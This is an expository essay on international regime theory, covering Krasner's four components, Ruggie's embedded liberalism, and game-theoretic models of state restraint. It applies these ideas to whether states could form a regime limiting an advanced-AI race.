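# International regimes: how shared expectations limit what states may do, and whether a regime for advanced AI could work

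## What an international regime is

An international regime is a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge in one area of international relations. Regimes exist for trade, the treatment of diplomats, the protection of the ozone layer and the control of nuclear materials. Some have long treaties and a permanent staff, while others have very little in writing. Scholars of international relations adopted the term in the 1970s to describe behavior they saw among states but could not easily explain.

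The concept of an international regime helps explain how states maintain order without a ruler above them. In *International responses to technology* (1975), John Ruggie pointed out that state behaviour is unpredictable only within limits, and that governments carry on complex dealings inside sets of mutual expectations. Robert Keohane, in *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982), worked from the premise that states have no higher authority to settle their disputes or protect them. Realism, which explains state behaviour by power and self-preservation, would lead one to expect few common rules in such a world.

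Advanced AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose systems at or near the current frontier, raises the same problem. Its effects cross borders, no world authority can license or forbid it, and a government that holds back has no assurance that its rivals will too. Governments and researchers therefore ask whether a regime for it is possible. Any such regime would limit states' discretion, which is their freedom to decide and act alone.

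### Where the concept came from

Ruggie and his teacher Ernst Haas adopted the word "regime" from legal scholars in the early 1970s, according to Emanuel Adler and Kathryn Sikkink in *What Made John Ruggie's World Transformation Theory and Practice Hang Together*. Ruggie's 1975 article dealt with technologies whose effects spilled over borders, including nuclear energy, satellites and weather modification. Other writers on the subject mostly studied international organisations and forecast how many more there would be. Ruggie thought this missed much of what states were doing together, and he used "regime" to mean the mutual expectations, rules, plans, organisational effort and money that a group of states has accepted.

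Others worded the definition differently. In their 1977 book *Power and Interdependence*, Keohane and Joseph Nye wrote of "sets of governing arrangements" that make behaviour regular and control its effects. Oran Young treated regimes as social institutions in a 1980 article on the difficulties of forming the concept, and he kept to that view. His 2012 *Regime Theory Thirty Years On* describes institutions as bundles of rights, rules and procedures that assign roles to the participants in a practice and regulate their dealings. It describes regimes as institutions that specialise in one issue.

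Most scholars now start from the definition Stephen Krasner (1982) gave in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, the introduction to an issue of the journal *International Organization* devoted to regimes. It matches the definition at the head of this section but adds that the principles, norms, rules and procedures may be implicit or explicit. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, calls it a collective definition, which scholars worked out at a conference. They developed it between late 1979 and late 1981, after two sharp rises in the oil price had upset the world economy and while tension between the United States and the Soviet Union was growing again. The political scientist M. J. Peterson recalls in E-International Relations' *International Regimes as Concept* that the concept also promised an alternative to two approaches in which the discipline had become stuck. One was the formal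 description of international organisations, and the other was a kind of theory that explained what governments did by underlying structures, such as the distribution of power, regardless of what governments thought they were doing.

The 1982 definition leaves out the money and organisational effort in Ruggie's 1975 version and adds principles and norms. It also makes shared expectations a requirement rather than one item on a list, so rules do not make a regime unless actors' expectations converge on them.

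### The four components

The table gives Krasner's definition of each component alongside examples from the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons, which centres on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

| Component | Meaning | Example from nuclear non-proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A shared belief about facts, causes or what is right | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states makes nuclear war more likely |
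| Norm | A standard of behaviour, stated as a right or an obligation | A state without nuclear weapons has an obligation not to acquire them |
| Rule | A specific instruction to act or not to act | Such a state must account for its nuclear material and admit inspectors to check the accounts |
| Decision-making procedure | An accepted way of making and carrying out collective choices | Members hold a review conference, normally every five years, and try to settle its final document by consensus |

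The parts depend on one another. A government that rejected the principle, believing that a wider spread of nuclear weapons would deter war, would have no reason to accept the norm except outside pressure. Without the norm, the inspections would be a pointless intrusion. The members need the procedure to decide together how to respond when circumstances change.

The first three components also run from the general to the specific. In *The Study of International Regimes*, Marc Levy, Oran Young and Michael Zürn (1995) place principles at the level of whole policy fields, such as security or economics, and norms at the level of a single issue. A norm is often still too general for anyone to tell whether a particular act breaks it. In their example, it is hard to say whether states have followed the trade norm that they should reduce their barriers on certain conditions. A rule that sets a target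 and a date for tariff cuts in one industry is much easier to check.

In practice, norms and rules can be hard to tell apart. The obligation not to acquire nuclear weapons, for example, is specific enough that one could call it a rule. Some critics have proposed dropping the distinctions and looking only at explicit injunctions. Levy and colleagues grant that the distinctions are approximate, but keep them because they do little harm and help in classifying regimes. The distinctions matter more to Krasner, who holds that principles and norms define a regime, while many different rules and procedures can serve the same principles and norms. Without a way to tell norms from rules, he could not tell whether a regime has changed its details or become a different regime.

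### Agreements, organisations and regularities

An agreement is narrower than a regime. Krasner describes agreements as ad hoc and often made only once, and says the purpose of a regime is to make them easier to reach. Keohane's 1982 article gives the example of the United States, Japan and the European Community bargaining over a particular tariff. They did so within the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade regime, whose principles, norms, rules and procedures affected the deal they could reach.

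Keohane asks why governments build regimes, which themselves take agreement, instead of striking each bargain as the need arises. His answer draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who worked out that independent parties can bargain to an efficient result without help if they have a clear law of liability, perfect information and negotiations that take no money or effort. If states had all three, regimes would be worthless. World politics has none of them, so a standing framework can be worth building if it supplies even part of what is missing. Keohane therefore compares regimes to long-term contracts and warns against treating them as weak governments. Members often bend, break or renegotiate the rules, and their main gain is a stable idea of how the others will behave.

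A regime is a social institution, whereas organisations are, as Levy and colleagues put it, material entities. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends out the nuclear inspectors, has a headquarters, a staff and a budget. The regime is the wider set of understandings under which governments let the inspectors in. The World Weather Watch, one of Ruggie's examples from 1975, has hardly any organisation in it. He wrote that it "is" national weather bureaus doing some things as they always had, some differently and some for the first time, all according to an agreed plan. Other regimes coincide with a single organisation, and some have no formal organisation at all. Ruggie also objected to the assumption that states must lose whatever power international organisations gain, since both may grow stronger as more matters become subject to public decision.

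A regime is harder to distinguish from a mere regularity of behaviour. Levy and colleagues note that "rule" has two meanings. States may do something "as a rule", meaning usually, or follow a rule, meaning that they act on a prescription. Behaviour can be regular without a prescription. In his 1984 book, Keohane uses "harmony" for situations in which the policies each government pursues for its own reasons happen to serve the others as well, so nobody has to adjust. Peterson adds that expectations may converge through shared fear, separate calculations of advantage or accident, and that none of these makes a regime.

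The Korean War of 1950 to 1953 is the standard example. The belligerents observed certain limits, such as not bombing sanctuaries, the rear areas beyond the battlefield from which the other side drew support. To an observer, this would have looked like a rule that both sides accepted. But Krasner reports that Robert Jervis, another contributor to the 1982 issue, did not consider the restraints a regime, because they rested purely on short-term calculations of interest. Behaviour changed as interest and power changed.

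In a regime, by contrast, a state gives up a short-term advantage because it expects others to do the same for it later, even though they have no specific obligation to. Krasner calls this principle reciprocity and borrows a comparison with friendship from the economist Fred Hirsch. The exchange between two friends is unlikely to balance at any moment, but over the years both benefit.

Jervis's distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply, because it depends on why a government held back, and its actions will often fit either reason. Young, writing in the same 1982 issue, doubted that a regularity could last long without becoming a regime. He argued that any lasting pattern creates expectations, that governments departing from it can then expect reproach, and that a recognised norm soon follows. His argument is part of a larger dispute over whether regimes have any effect of their own.

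Levy and colleagues offer a more practical test, with three signs that states are acting on rules:

- clear violations remain the exception
- the injured parties protest and appeal, openly or by implication, to the rules
- the violators do not deny the rules to which the protests appeal.

Levy and colleagues call a regime "classic" when states' expectations have converged and states regularly refer to explicit rules, as with trade under the GATT and the protection of the ozone layer. A regime is "tacit" when expectations have converged but the rules remain informal, as with the spheres of influence that the superpowers respected after the Second World War. It is a "dead letter" when the rules are explicit but expectations have not converged, as with the many truces in Bosnia in the 1990s. Levy and colleagues admit that such cases cast doubt on using the word "regime" for rules that exist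 only on paper, and Peterson would not use it for them at all. It is also a mistake to infer a regime from behaviour alone and then use the regime to explain that behaviour, because the argument is circular.

### How regimes change

Krasner distinguishes three kinds of change. In a change within a regime, members alter rules or procedures but keep the principles and norms. Ruggie called this norm-governed change. During the 1970s, for instance, private banks took over much of the lending to countries that could not cover their foreign payments, which changed the rules for dealing with such deficits. Members kept the norm that access to this kind of finance should be controlled and should depend on the borrower's conduct. In a similar case that Ruggie describes, governments had revised the nuclear safeguards system several times by 1975 without giving up its purpose.

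A regime is replaced or disappears when its principles and norms change. Krasner's example of replacement is the world economy before and after the Second World War. The older liberal order favoured extending the market. Under the post-war order, markets remained, but states were also supposed to contain the social and economic disruption that markets cause at home.

A regime can also weaken, which happens when its components no longer fit together or when practice increasingly departs from them. Krasner's example is the long-standing regime that protects foreign envoys. Governments bug embassies, give spies diplomatic cover and fail to provide adequate police protection, and terrorists assassinate diplomats. He sees these only as signs of weakening, because those responsible act secretly and do not challenge the regime's basic principles and norms. By contrast, the Iranian government approved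 of the groups' seizure of American diplomats in Tehran in 1979, and Krasner concludes that Iran violated the regime's principles and norms as well as its rules.

Secrecy is weaker evidence that a government accepts a norm than Krasner suggests. A hidden microphone works only while nobody knows about it, so a government would conceal it whatever it thought of diplomatic privilege. A government's response after being caught is better evidence. Denying the act does not challenge the norm, but defending it in public, as Iran's leaders did, does. This test is close to the last of the signs that Levy and colleagues look for.

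Observers can disagree about which kind of change they are seeing even when every act is public. In the 1970s the members of the GATT allowed special treatment for developing countries, which broke the norm that each member should treat all the others equally well. The industrialised states described this as a temporary exception and, at American insistence, added the concept of "graduation", under which countries would come to accept the ordinary rules as they developed. On that reading, the change took place within the regime. Speakers for the developing countries argued that redistribution and equity ought to replace non-discrimination and efficiency as the basic norms, so for them the regime itself was changing. Krasner thought the regime had weakened and nothing had replaced it. All of them were looking at the same tariff preferences but differed over whether the old norms still held,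 and Krasner concedes that observing behaviour cannot settle that question.

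## Regimes as shared understandings

Krasner's concession implies that behaviour alone is not enough evidence, since two observers can watch the same tariff preferences and disagree about whether the old norms still hold. Ruggie (1982), in *International regimes, transactions, and change*, argued that observers should look at how governments interpret one another's acts, because a regime rests on the understandings its members share.

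His argument starts from the definition of regimes as social institutions around which actors' expectations converge in a given area. He adds that any social institution limits its members' discretion on the matters it covers. For example, if the members of a trade regime all expect a partner to consult them before it restricts imports, a government that skips the consultation can still close its border, but it has to deal with partners who regard this as a breach. He concludes that because a regime consists of converging expectations and limited discretion, it has an intersubjective quality. It exists in the understandings its members share, rather than in any one member's mind or in physical facts alone, so one government cannot abolish it by changing its mind, and nobody can learn all of it from the text of a treaty.

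Ruggie covers the second step only briefly. He assumes it holds for social institutions in general and does not explain how an expectation restrains a government that has a strong reason to ignore it. He is more interested in what follows if regimes do restrain governments.

### The comparison with language

Ruggie compares regimes to language. People who share a language can usually work out what a new expression means, even if it is incorrect. They may "understand" it both by grasping what the speaker meant and by being willing to let it pass. Governments in a regime can do the same with an act that no rule covers.

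He takes the term "generative grammar" from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who used it for the rules that let speakers produce and recognise sentences they have never heard. A regime's grammar is the underlying principles of order and meaning that shape how it forms and changes. A list of a regime's treaties, rules and committees would therefore miss much of it, as a dictionary leaves out much of what a speaker knows.

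In Ruggie's account, an observer cannot tell from an act alone whether it deviates from a regime. The answer also depends on what intention the other members attribute to the act and whether they find the act acceptable.

Ruggie's best example is France in 1968. After the unrest of that May, the French government imposed emergency measures against imports. The GATT allowed import restrictions to protect a country's balance of payments, but France had strong reserves and only feared that a problem might arise. It asked its trading partners for "sympathy and understanding". They approved the measures, but stressed that the circumstances were exceptional and pointed out the danger of a precedent. France soon dropped the measures. Gerard and Victoria Curzon, who studied how the GATT worked in practice, described this as the complicity between governments when a problem at home forces one of them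 into unpopular trade measures. Ruggie accepts the description, but he regards such complicity as the essence of a regime. The partners' worry about precedent supports him, because governments that had stopped caring about the rule would have had no reason to protect it.

Unlike a language, which serves whatever purposes its speakers have, a regime contains beliefs about what is right, along with rights and obligations that its members regard as legitimate. Ruggie therefore places regimes in the realm of political authority. He follows the management theorist Chester Barnard, who described authority as people's willingness and capacity to submit to the needs of a cooperative system. Authority in that sense does not require a superior, so it can exist among states with no ruler above them.

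### Power and social purpose

Ruggie sees political authority as a fusion of power with legitimate social purpose. Social purpose means the ends for which people think it right to use the power of the state, such as keeping a currency's value fixed in gold or keeping people in work. He was arguing against hegemonic stability theory, the prevailing explanation of economic regimes, which relied on power. According to that theory, a single dominant economy, or hegemon, brings about an open world economy with strong regimes. When the hegemon declines, the regimes weaken and governments go back to protecting their own industries.

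Ruggie does not call this theory wrong, but he argues that power can predict the form of an international order, not its content. The Dutch dominated the world economy in the 17th century, yet states at the time followed mercantilist policies, which used trade to build national power. If Germany had won the Second World War, it would also have been dominant, but its plans for the world economy were the opposite of those the Allies agreed on at Bretton Woods in 1944.

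If power and purpose can vary separately, there are four possible combinations.

| | The leading economic powers share a social purpose | They do not share one |
|---|---|---|
| **One state predominates** | The Bretton Woods order after the Second World War | Dutch supremacy in the 17th century |
| **No state predominates** | The period after 1971, imperfectly | The years between the world wars, approximately |

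Ruggie was most interested in the period after 1971, because the two explanations make different predictions about it. Hegemonic stability theory predicts that regimes decay as the dominant power declines, whereas Ruggie expected their principles and norms to last as long as the shared purpose did.

Ruggie uses the interwar years to show that purpose matters. Before 1914, under the gold standard, monetary policy aimed above all to maintain the currency's value in gold. A country that lost gold to its trading partners was supposed to let credit, prices and incomes fall at home until its payments balanced again, and few people expected the government to prevent this. After the First World War, people did expect the government to step in. More of them could vote, working-class parties had entered politics, and demands for protection against the market came from nearly every side. Ragnar Nurkse,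 who examined the period for the League of Nations, found that central banks' foreign and domestic assets moved in opposite directions far more often than in the same direction. The banks were cushioning their economies against outside pressure that the gold standard required them to pass on. Even so, one international conference after another called for a return to the old principles. Ruggie concludes that these efforts would have failed even with a hegemon to lead them.

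That conclusion is stronger than his evidence. Ruggie grants that the failure had many other causes, and that power and purpose changed together over these years, so nobody can be certain what would have happened if only one had changed. His classification of the period is also open to question. He describes the demand for social protection as almost universal but classes the interwar years as lacking a common purpose, because some governments used trade as a weapon and the rest intervened in their economies in too many different ways. The industrial countries still disagreed about the forms and depth of intervention after 1945, yet he classes them as sharing a purpose because they all accepted the objective. Both judgements are defensible, but an analyst who already knows which regimes lasted could easily use that knowledge to decide whether governments shared a purpose.

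### Embedded liberalism

Ruggie called the purpose behind the post-war economic order "embedded liberalism". He took "embedded" from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued that economies are normally part of the society around them and that the free market of the 19th century was an exception. Under the post-war compromise, governments would open their economies to one another on common terms, as they had failed to do in the 1930s. In return, each could intervene at home to protect employment and stability, which the gold standard had ruled out.

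The compromise limited states' discretion through rules on money, which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) oversaw, and rules on trade, which the GATT set out.

| Matter | What governments agreed not to do | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign payments | Restrict the exchange of currency for current transactions, such as paying for imports | Control movements of capital |
| Exchange rates | Make large changes in the currency's official value without the IMF's agreement | Make changes of less than 10 per cent without IMF objection, and larger ones to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium" |
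| Trade preferences | Give one member better terms than another | Keep existing preferences, and form customs unions and free trade areas |
| Import quotas | Limit the quantity of imports as a general practice | Use quotas to protect the balance of payments, or alongside support for farm prices |
| Tariffs | Take back agreed tariff cuts at will | Take emergency action if imports resulting from a past cut threatened a domestic producer |

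Many of the permissions served the same purpose. The IMF could not oppose a change in a country's exchange rate on the ground that the country's own social policies had made it necessary. A government could use import quotas when its payments difficulties came from a policy of full employment. The IMF would also lend to countries that were short of foreign currency, so they did not have to correct every deficit immediately by cutting spending at home.

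American power explains some of this. The British economist John Maynard Keynes wanted a fund that could create $25 billion to $30 billion in new credit. The American plan began at $5 billion, and the two governments settled on $8.8 billion, which members had to pay in. Ruggie also grants that a multilateral order won acceptance because the United States was extraordinarily powerful and persistent. The economist Peter Kenen told him that this was truer of trade than of money, because the general design of the monetary regime rested on a wide consensus and would have been much the same without a hegemon.

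But the United States failed to remove many of the exceptions it disliked from the trade rules, and about 70 per cent of Britain's trade preferences survived the negotiations of 1947. Ruggie attributes the exceptions to a social purpose that the industrial countries shared. He therefore rejects the view that the post-war regimes were free-market regimes in which governments cheated a great deal. An import quota that protected employment could be part of what members had agreed to.

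Ruggie holds that governments could cushion their economies against disturbances from abroad, but only in proportion to the disturbance and in ways compatible with the long-term growth of international trade and payments. He uses this standard to judge later conduct. Whether an act met it depended on how the other members of the regime judged the act's intention and consequences.

### The changes after 1971

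In 1971 the United States stopped converting dollars into gold for other governments. Soon afterwards the major currencies began to float, so their exchange rates moved with the market. Both changes broke the IMF's original articles. Many observers wrote of the collapse of Bretton Woods, and some expected a rush into protectionism.

Ruggie argued that most of the change was norm-governed. As American power declined, governments would need new rules and procedures that relied less on the United States. The principles and norms would remain because the industrial countries still shared the purpose behind them.

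For money, the argument depends on separating the instrument, fixed exchange rates, from the norm that governments should not push down their currencies to gain an advantage over their neighbours. Ruggie thought this norm was well enough established by the 1970s to survive without fixed rates. Large flows of speculative money had made those rates hard to defend, and defending them interfered with domestic policy. Governments widely believed that floating would give them more room for domestic policy, as the original compromise had intended, although it gave them less than its supporters had promised. In a later essay, *Embedded Liberalism Revisited*, Ruggie added that the major currencies were still freely convertible into one another on equal terms. He considered this a greater achievement than either fixed rates or the link to gold, and one so taken for granted that people rarely mentioned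 it.

The evidence on trade is more mixed. The Tokyo Round of GATT negotiations in the 1970s cut tariffs further, and world trade kept growing. But importing governments increasingly avoided the GATT's emergency procedure and instead pressed exporting countries to accept "voluntary" limits, often by threatening to use the procedure if they refused. Many of these deals were between industries rather than governments, outside the GATT's supervision. Ruggie argued that the damage was small, since the GATT estimated that import restrictions in force or seriously threatened would affect only about 3 to 5 per cent of world trade. The formal agreements of this kind also provided for exports to keep growing, though more slowly than under free trade. He read them as a way to slow economic change and limit the social harm of adjustment.

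This part of his case relies heavily on tariff levels and trade figures, and it does not establish whether the exporting countries thought the limits were acceptable or gave in to a threat. By his own standard, whether there was a deviation depends on which of these happened.

A second difficulty is that the years after 1971 separate the two explanations only if American dominance declined, and Ruggie himself calls the notion of decline imprecise and easy to exaggerate. If the United States remained dominant, hegemonic stability theory would also predict that the regimes would survive. The period therefore shows that regimes can change many of their rules without collapsing, but it is weaker evidence that shared purpose held them together.

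Governments also never fully extended the compromise to developing countries, as Ruggie acknowledges. The IMF often made its loans to these countries conditional on austerity, though it had relaxed some of its conditions by 1980. The industrial countries had designed the compromise to spare themselves such austerity. Saying that "states" shared an understanding can hide that some states wrote it and others had to accept it.

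### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Kratochwil and Ruggie (1986), in *International organization*, used the argument to criticize the way scholars studied regimes as contradictory. Most scholars defined regimes by converging expectations, which are a matter of shared meaning, but studied them with methods that treat states like physical objects. They observed what states did and inferred any meaning from that behavior.

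Kratochwil and Ruggie object to inferring what governments mean from what they do, the way economists often infer what consumers want from what they buy. They say this method assumes that behaviour reveals shared meaning, which is what the scholar needs to find out. They make a similar objection to laboratory games about cooperation, because players who cannot talk have to communicate through their moves, while governments can also explain their actions. In the French case, someone who saw only the import restrictions would record a broken rule and miss the request, the discussion and the approval.

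A further problem is that a norm may still be valid after it is broken. In the standard model of scientific explanation, a single contrary case can refute a general law, but not a norm, because norms concern how people ought to behave. In Kratochwil and Ruggie's example, a drunk driver violates the law against drunk driving but does not refute it, and the law might survive even if half the population broke it. Much depends on how the community judges violations and responds to them. Norms can also guide governments before they formally apply. European governments did not accept the full obligation to make their currencies convertible until 1958, but the norm had already guided their policies towards that step for some years.

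Kratochwil and Ruggie therefore want scholars to study what governments say to one another about their conduct. The evidence includes the justifications a government offers, its pleas for understanding or admissions of guilt, and whether other governments respond to its reasons. They argue that scholars may learn more about a regime's strength from these exchanges than from behaviour. International organisations help produce this evidence because their reviews and meetings require members to explain themselves. According to Adler and Sikkink, the article gave later research on norms some of its theoretical and methodological arguments. Much of that research belonged to constructivism, the school that explains world politics partly by shared ideas and identities.

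Kratochwil and Ruggie argue that a norm "guides" behaviour but does not cause it in the way that a bullet through the heart causes death. That may be true, but it makes it harder to tell how much difference a norm made. Governments might exchange excuses in the language of a regime for years while doing what they would have done anyway, so evidence that states share an understanding does not by itself show that the understanding changed their conduct.

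### A test that the theory could fail

An obvious objection to this account is that nothing could prove it wrong. If governments obey a norm, its defenders can say that it works. If governments break it and apologise, defenders can say the apology shows that they accept it. If they break it and say nothing, a determined defender can still claim that everyone understood the reason. Governments also lie, and a powerful government's partners may accept whatever excuse it gives.

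Kratochwil and Ruggie answer part of the objection by saying that scholars should treat official statements as judiciously as any other evidence. If power affects what governments say or accept, scholars should study how, rather than ignore the statements. They add that behaviour alone would be enough to judge a norm in one limiting case, when non-compliance is "widespread, persistent, and unexcused".

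So the account does rule something out. But the limiting case is extreme, and a norm could lose its force long before governments reached it, for instance if they kept making excuses that nobody examined. Scholars also cannot identify the case from behaviour alone, because they need to know what governments said to tell whether a violation was unexcused.

A more usable test would look at the response to each departure from the norm. The analyst should first write down the supposed norm, the states that supposedly share it and what would count as a clear departure. Otherwise it is too easy to redefine the norm after every violation. Several findings would then be evidence that no shared understanding exists:

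- The government that departed from the norm gives no reason, or cites only its own interests and shows no sign of owing the others an explanation.
- The injured states complain about the damage, and perhaps retaliate, without claiming that anyone broke an obligation.
- Other governments respond in the same way to good and bad excuses, or their response depends only on how powerful the offender is.
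- Governments cannot agree on which acts would be breaches, and further cases do not bring them closer.

The first two findings are the opposite of the signs of rule-following that Levy and colleagues proposed. The third is probably the most informative because it is the hardest to fake. An excuse is easy to write, but governments that accept one usually lose something by doing so. France's partners accepted restrictions on their own exports, on grounds that would not have covered a country without an emergency.

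No single finding would be decisive. Silence after a violation may mean that nobody recognises the norm, or that weaker states are afraid to protest. An analyst can try to tell these explanations apart by comparing how governments treat the same excuse from a strong state and a weak one, or by reading what officials wrote in private. The case against a shared understanding is strong when several of the findings occur together across repeated violations.

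The "voluntary" export limits of the 1970s fare worse on this test than on Ruggie's trade figures. Importing governments made threats, and they often struck the deals outside the forum where they would have had to justify them. They did not openly reject the GATT's norms, though, which suggests that the norms were strained but had not disappeared.

The tariff preferences for developing countries give a different result. The industrialised states defended them as a temporary exception, which presupposes a norm of equal treatment. The developing countries wanted to replace that norm and offered no excuse for breaking it. This suggests that the industrialised states still shared an understanding about equal treatment, but that the GATT's members as a whole did not.

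## How expectations converge

France's trading partners could judge its emergency measures in 1968 because they already shared an understanding of what the trade regime was for. In *Coordination and collaboration* (1982, reprinted with slight changes in his 1990 book *Why Nations Cooperate*), Arthur Stein asked instead why states that pursue only their own interests and choose independently would come to expect restraint from one another. In *Integrating theories of international regimes*, Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger class explanations based on states' interests as neoliberal, in contrast to realism and to cognitivism, which relies on what actors know and believe.

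Stein uses game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a game, each player has a set of actions and a payoff for each result, a number showing how much the player values that result. A dominant strategy is an action that serves a player best whatever the other player does. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

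### Collaboration and coordination

Stein argues that a regime exists only when states' behaviour results from joint decisions. States have no reason to decide jointly when their interests are in harmony, as with some disaster relief. A regime will also not form if independent choices give one state its favourite result and leave the other aggrieved, because the satisfied state has no reason to change anything. Stein's example is "voluntary" export restraint, which is also poor evidence of a shared understanding.

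States have a reason to decide jointly in what Stein calls a dilemma of common interests, where independent choices lead to a result that every player likes less than another available one. The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma, shown below for two states that can each restrain their armaments or race. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
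| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy for A, and likewise for B, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3 by holding back.

Game theorists label the four payoffs T for the temptation to race alone (5), R for the reward of mutual restraint (3), P for the punishment of mutual racing (1), and S for the "sucker's payoff" of restraining alone (0). In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. R must also exceed the average of T and S, so that two states cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both showing restraint.

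Stein puts arms races, trade barriers and overfishing in this class. Overfishing belongs here because, as Stein points out, each state would rather share in emptying the sea than hold back while others fish without limit. An empty sea is therefore not the worst result for a state, though it may seem to be.

The remedy is collaboration. Because every member would gain by cheating, they must define cheating precisely and be able to detect it quickly. The US-Soviet agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) therefore dealt at length with compliance and verification. The International Coffee Agreement, which divided a market among exporters, also needed elaborate monitoring.

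In a dilemma of common aversions, states disagree about which result is best but agree on one they want to avoid. For example, two states may need compatible equipment but each prefer its own technical standard.

| | B uses A's standard | B uses its own standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses its own standard** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's standard** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Neither state has a dominant strategy, and there are two equilibria. The states need coordination, through a convention that lets each predict what the other will do. In civil aviation, for example, every flight control centre must have enough English speakers on duty to direct pilots who do not know the local language. A Mexican pilot may still speak Spanish to a controller in Madrid, but pilots and controllers with no other common language can count on English.

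Coordination conventions are self-enforcing, because a state that departs from one immediately hurts itself, even if nobody retaliates. States therefore have no reason to depart from a convention secretly. A government that departs from one is usually protesting publicly, and accepts some harm to itself to push the others towards the equilibrium it prefers.

Some situations allow either remedy. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each most wants to go straight while the other swerves. They can agree on who gives way, which is coordination, or both can swerve and accept their second choice. If both are to swerve, they need assurances like those in an arms agreement, because each would do better by going straight once the other had committed to swerving.

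### How much confidence restraint requires

States may also fail to achieve mutual restraint even when they prefer it to every other outcome. In an assurance game, each side will restrain itself only if it is confident enough that the other will too. The restraint might concern missiles or, between the United States and China, advanced AI.

Suppose that mutual restraint pays each state 4, mutual racing pays 2, and restraining alone pays 0. Let w be the payoff for racing alone, and let p be the probability that a state assigns to the other's restraint. The state then expects 4p from restraint, and wp + 2(1 − p) from racing. Restraint is at least as good when

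4p ≥ wp + 2(1 − p), which gives p ≥ 2/(6 − w) when w is below 6.

| Payoff for racing alone (w) | Confidence needed (p) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 3.5 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| Above 4 | No confidence is enough |

If the payoff from racing alone, w, is 3, both states like mutual restraint best, but each will race unless it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to hold back. If w is above 4, each state prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A small change in how much a government expects to gain by getting ahead can therefore change the kind of problem it faces.

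How confident a state must be that others will show restraint also depends on how it would fare if they didn't. If restraining alone were worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold at w = 3 would fall from two-thirds to one-half. A government can therefore lower the confidence it needs by building a defence, or by keeping a reserve that would let it catch up.

Stein considered a regime unnecessary in this game, because two states that know each other's preferences will choose the result they both like best. He made a partial exception for extradition. Some states will return fugitives if they have an informal assurance that other states will too, but some insist on a treaty, which Stein was willing to call an "assurance regime".

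Stein's condition is hard for rivals to meet. A government can see another's missiles more easily than it can see w, the value the other places on getting ahead. If it suspects that w is above 4, it has reason to race, even if the suspicion is wrong. It will also race if it considers only the worst outcome of each choice, since restraint could yield 0 and racing yields at least 2. The assurance game is therefore hard for governments that cannot read each other's intentions, though it may look like the easiest of these games.

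### Restraint when cheating pays

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a state does better by defecting even if it is confident that the other will cooperate. But governments deal with each other repeatedly, and Keohane argued in his 1984 book that the prospect of future dealings can make restraint rational even for purely selfish states.

Suppose that two states play the prisoner's dilemma round after round, with no fixed end. Each restrains itself until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then races in every later round. This policy is permanent retaliation. Two more symbols are needed:

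- δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state gives to a payoff one round from now compared with the same payoff today. It is close to 1 for a patient government that expects the relationship to last.
- n is the number of rounds for which a cheat collects T before the other side finds out and retaliates.

A state that always restrains itself receives R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat receives T for n rounds and P in every round after that, which is worth [T(1 − δⁿ) + Pδⁿ]/(1 − δ). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when

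δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5.

| Rounds before discovery (n) | Lowest δ at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

Slow detection thus has the same effect as impatience. A government that values the next round at 0.8 times the current one would keep an agreement if breaches were discovered after one round, but break it if discovery took four.

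The formula also shows that restraint is easier when exploiting the other side is only slightly better than cooperating, and when mutual racing is much worse. Robert Jervis makes both points in a passage quoted in *Theories of International Regimes* (Haggard and Simmons, 1987). He adds that it helps if being exploited is only slightly worse than mutual racing. The formula omits S, the payoff from being exploited, because it covers only the temptation to cheat on a partner who is holding back, not whether a state would risk holding back in the first place.

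Stein doubted that repetition would often be enough between states. The argument requires the game to continue indefinitely, but states can disappear, so a government concerned with survival will see the game as finite. He also thought that fear of exploitation would make states race unless they had an agreement.

The first objection is weaker if nobody knows when the game will end, because the risk of it ending only lowers δ. A known last round would do more harm, because neither side would have a reason to hold back in it, so neither would have a reason in the round before, and so on back to the start. Keohane cites the political scientist Russell Hardin for the view that people do not reason this way when there are very many rounds.

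Fear of exploitation is harder to dismiss, because permanent racing by both sides is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Each state has to choose between beginning with restraint, backed by retaliation, and racing from the start, without knowing which the other will choose. If δ is 0.9 and each side discovers the other's racing after one round, the average payoffs per round are 3 if both begin with restraint, 1 if both race, and, if only one races, 1.4 for the state that races and 0.9 for the other. These payoffs make an easy assurance game, since beginning with restraint is the better choice if a state sees at least a 6 per cent chance that the other will do the same. If discovery takes four rounds, the chance must be about 36 per cent. Fast detection therefore discourages cheating and also makes it less risky to begin with restraint.

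Governments have less harsh policies than permanent retaliation. One is "tit for tat", which Keohane discusses and the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied. A player begins by cooperating and then does whatever the other player did in the previous round. Axelrod showed that this policy does well in many settings if players value the future enough, and that cooperation can spread among selfish players if it starts in a large enough cluster. The readiness to retaliate is essential because a selfish player does best by cheating a partner who never retaliates.

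### What a regime adds

Two governments could in principle arrive at restraint without a regime, by watching each other. Keohane argues that a regime improves their chances by giving them better information, making agreements easier to reach and giving each government more to lose if it cheats.

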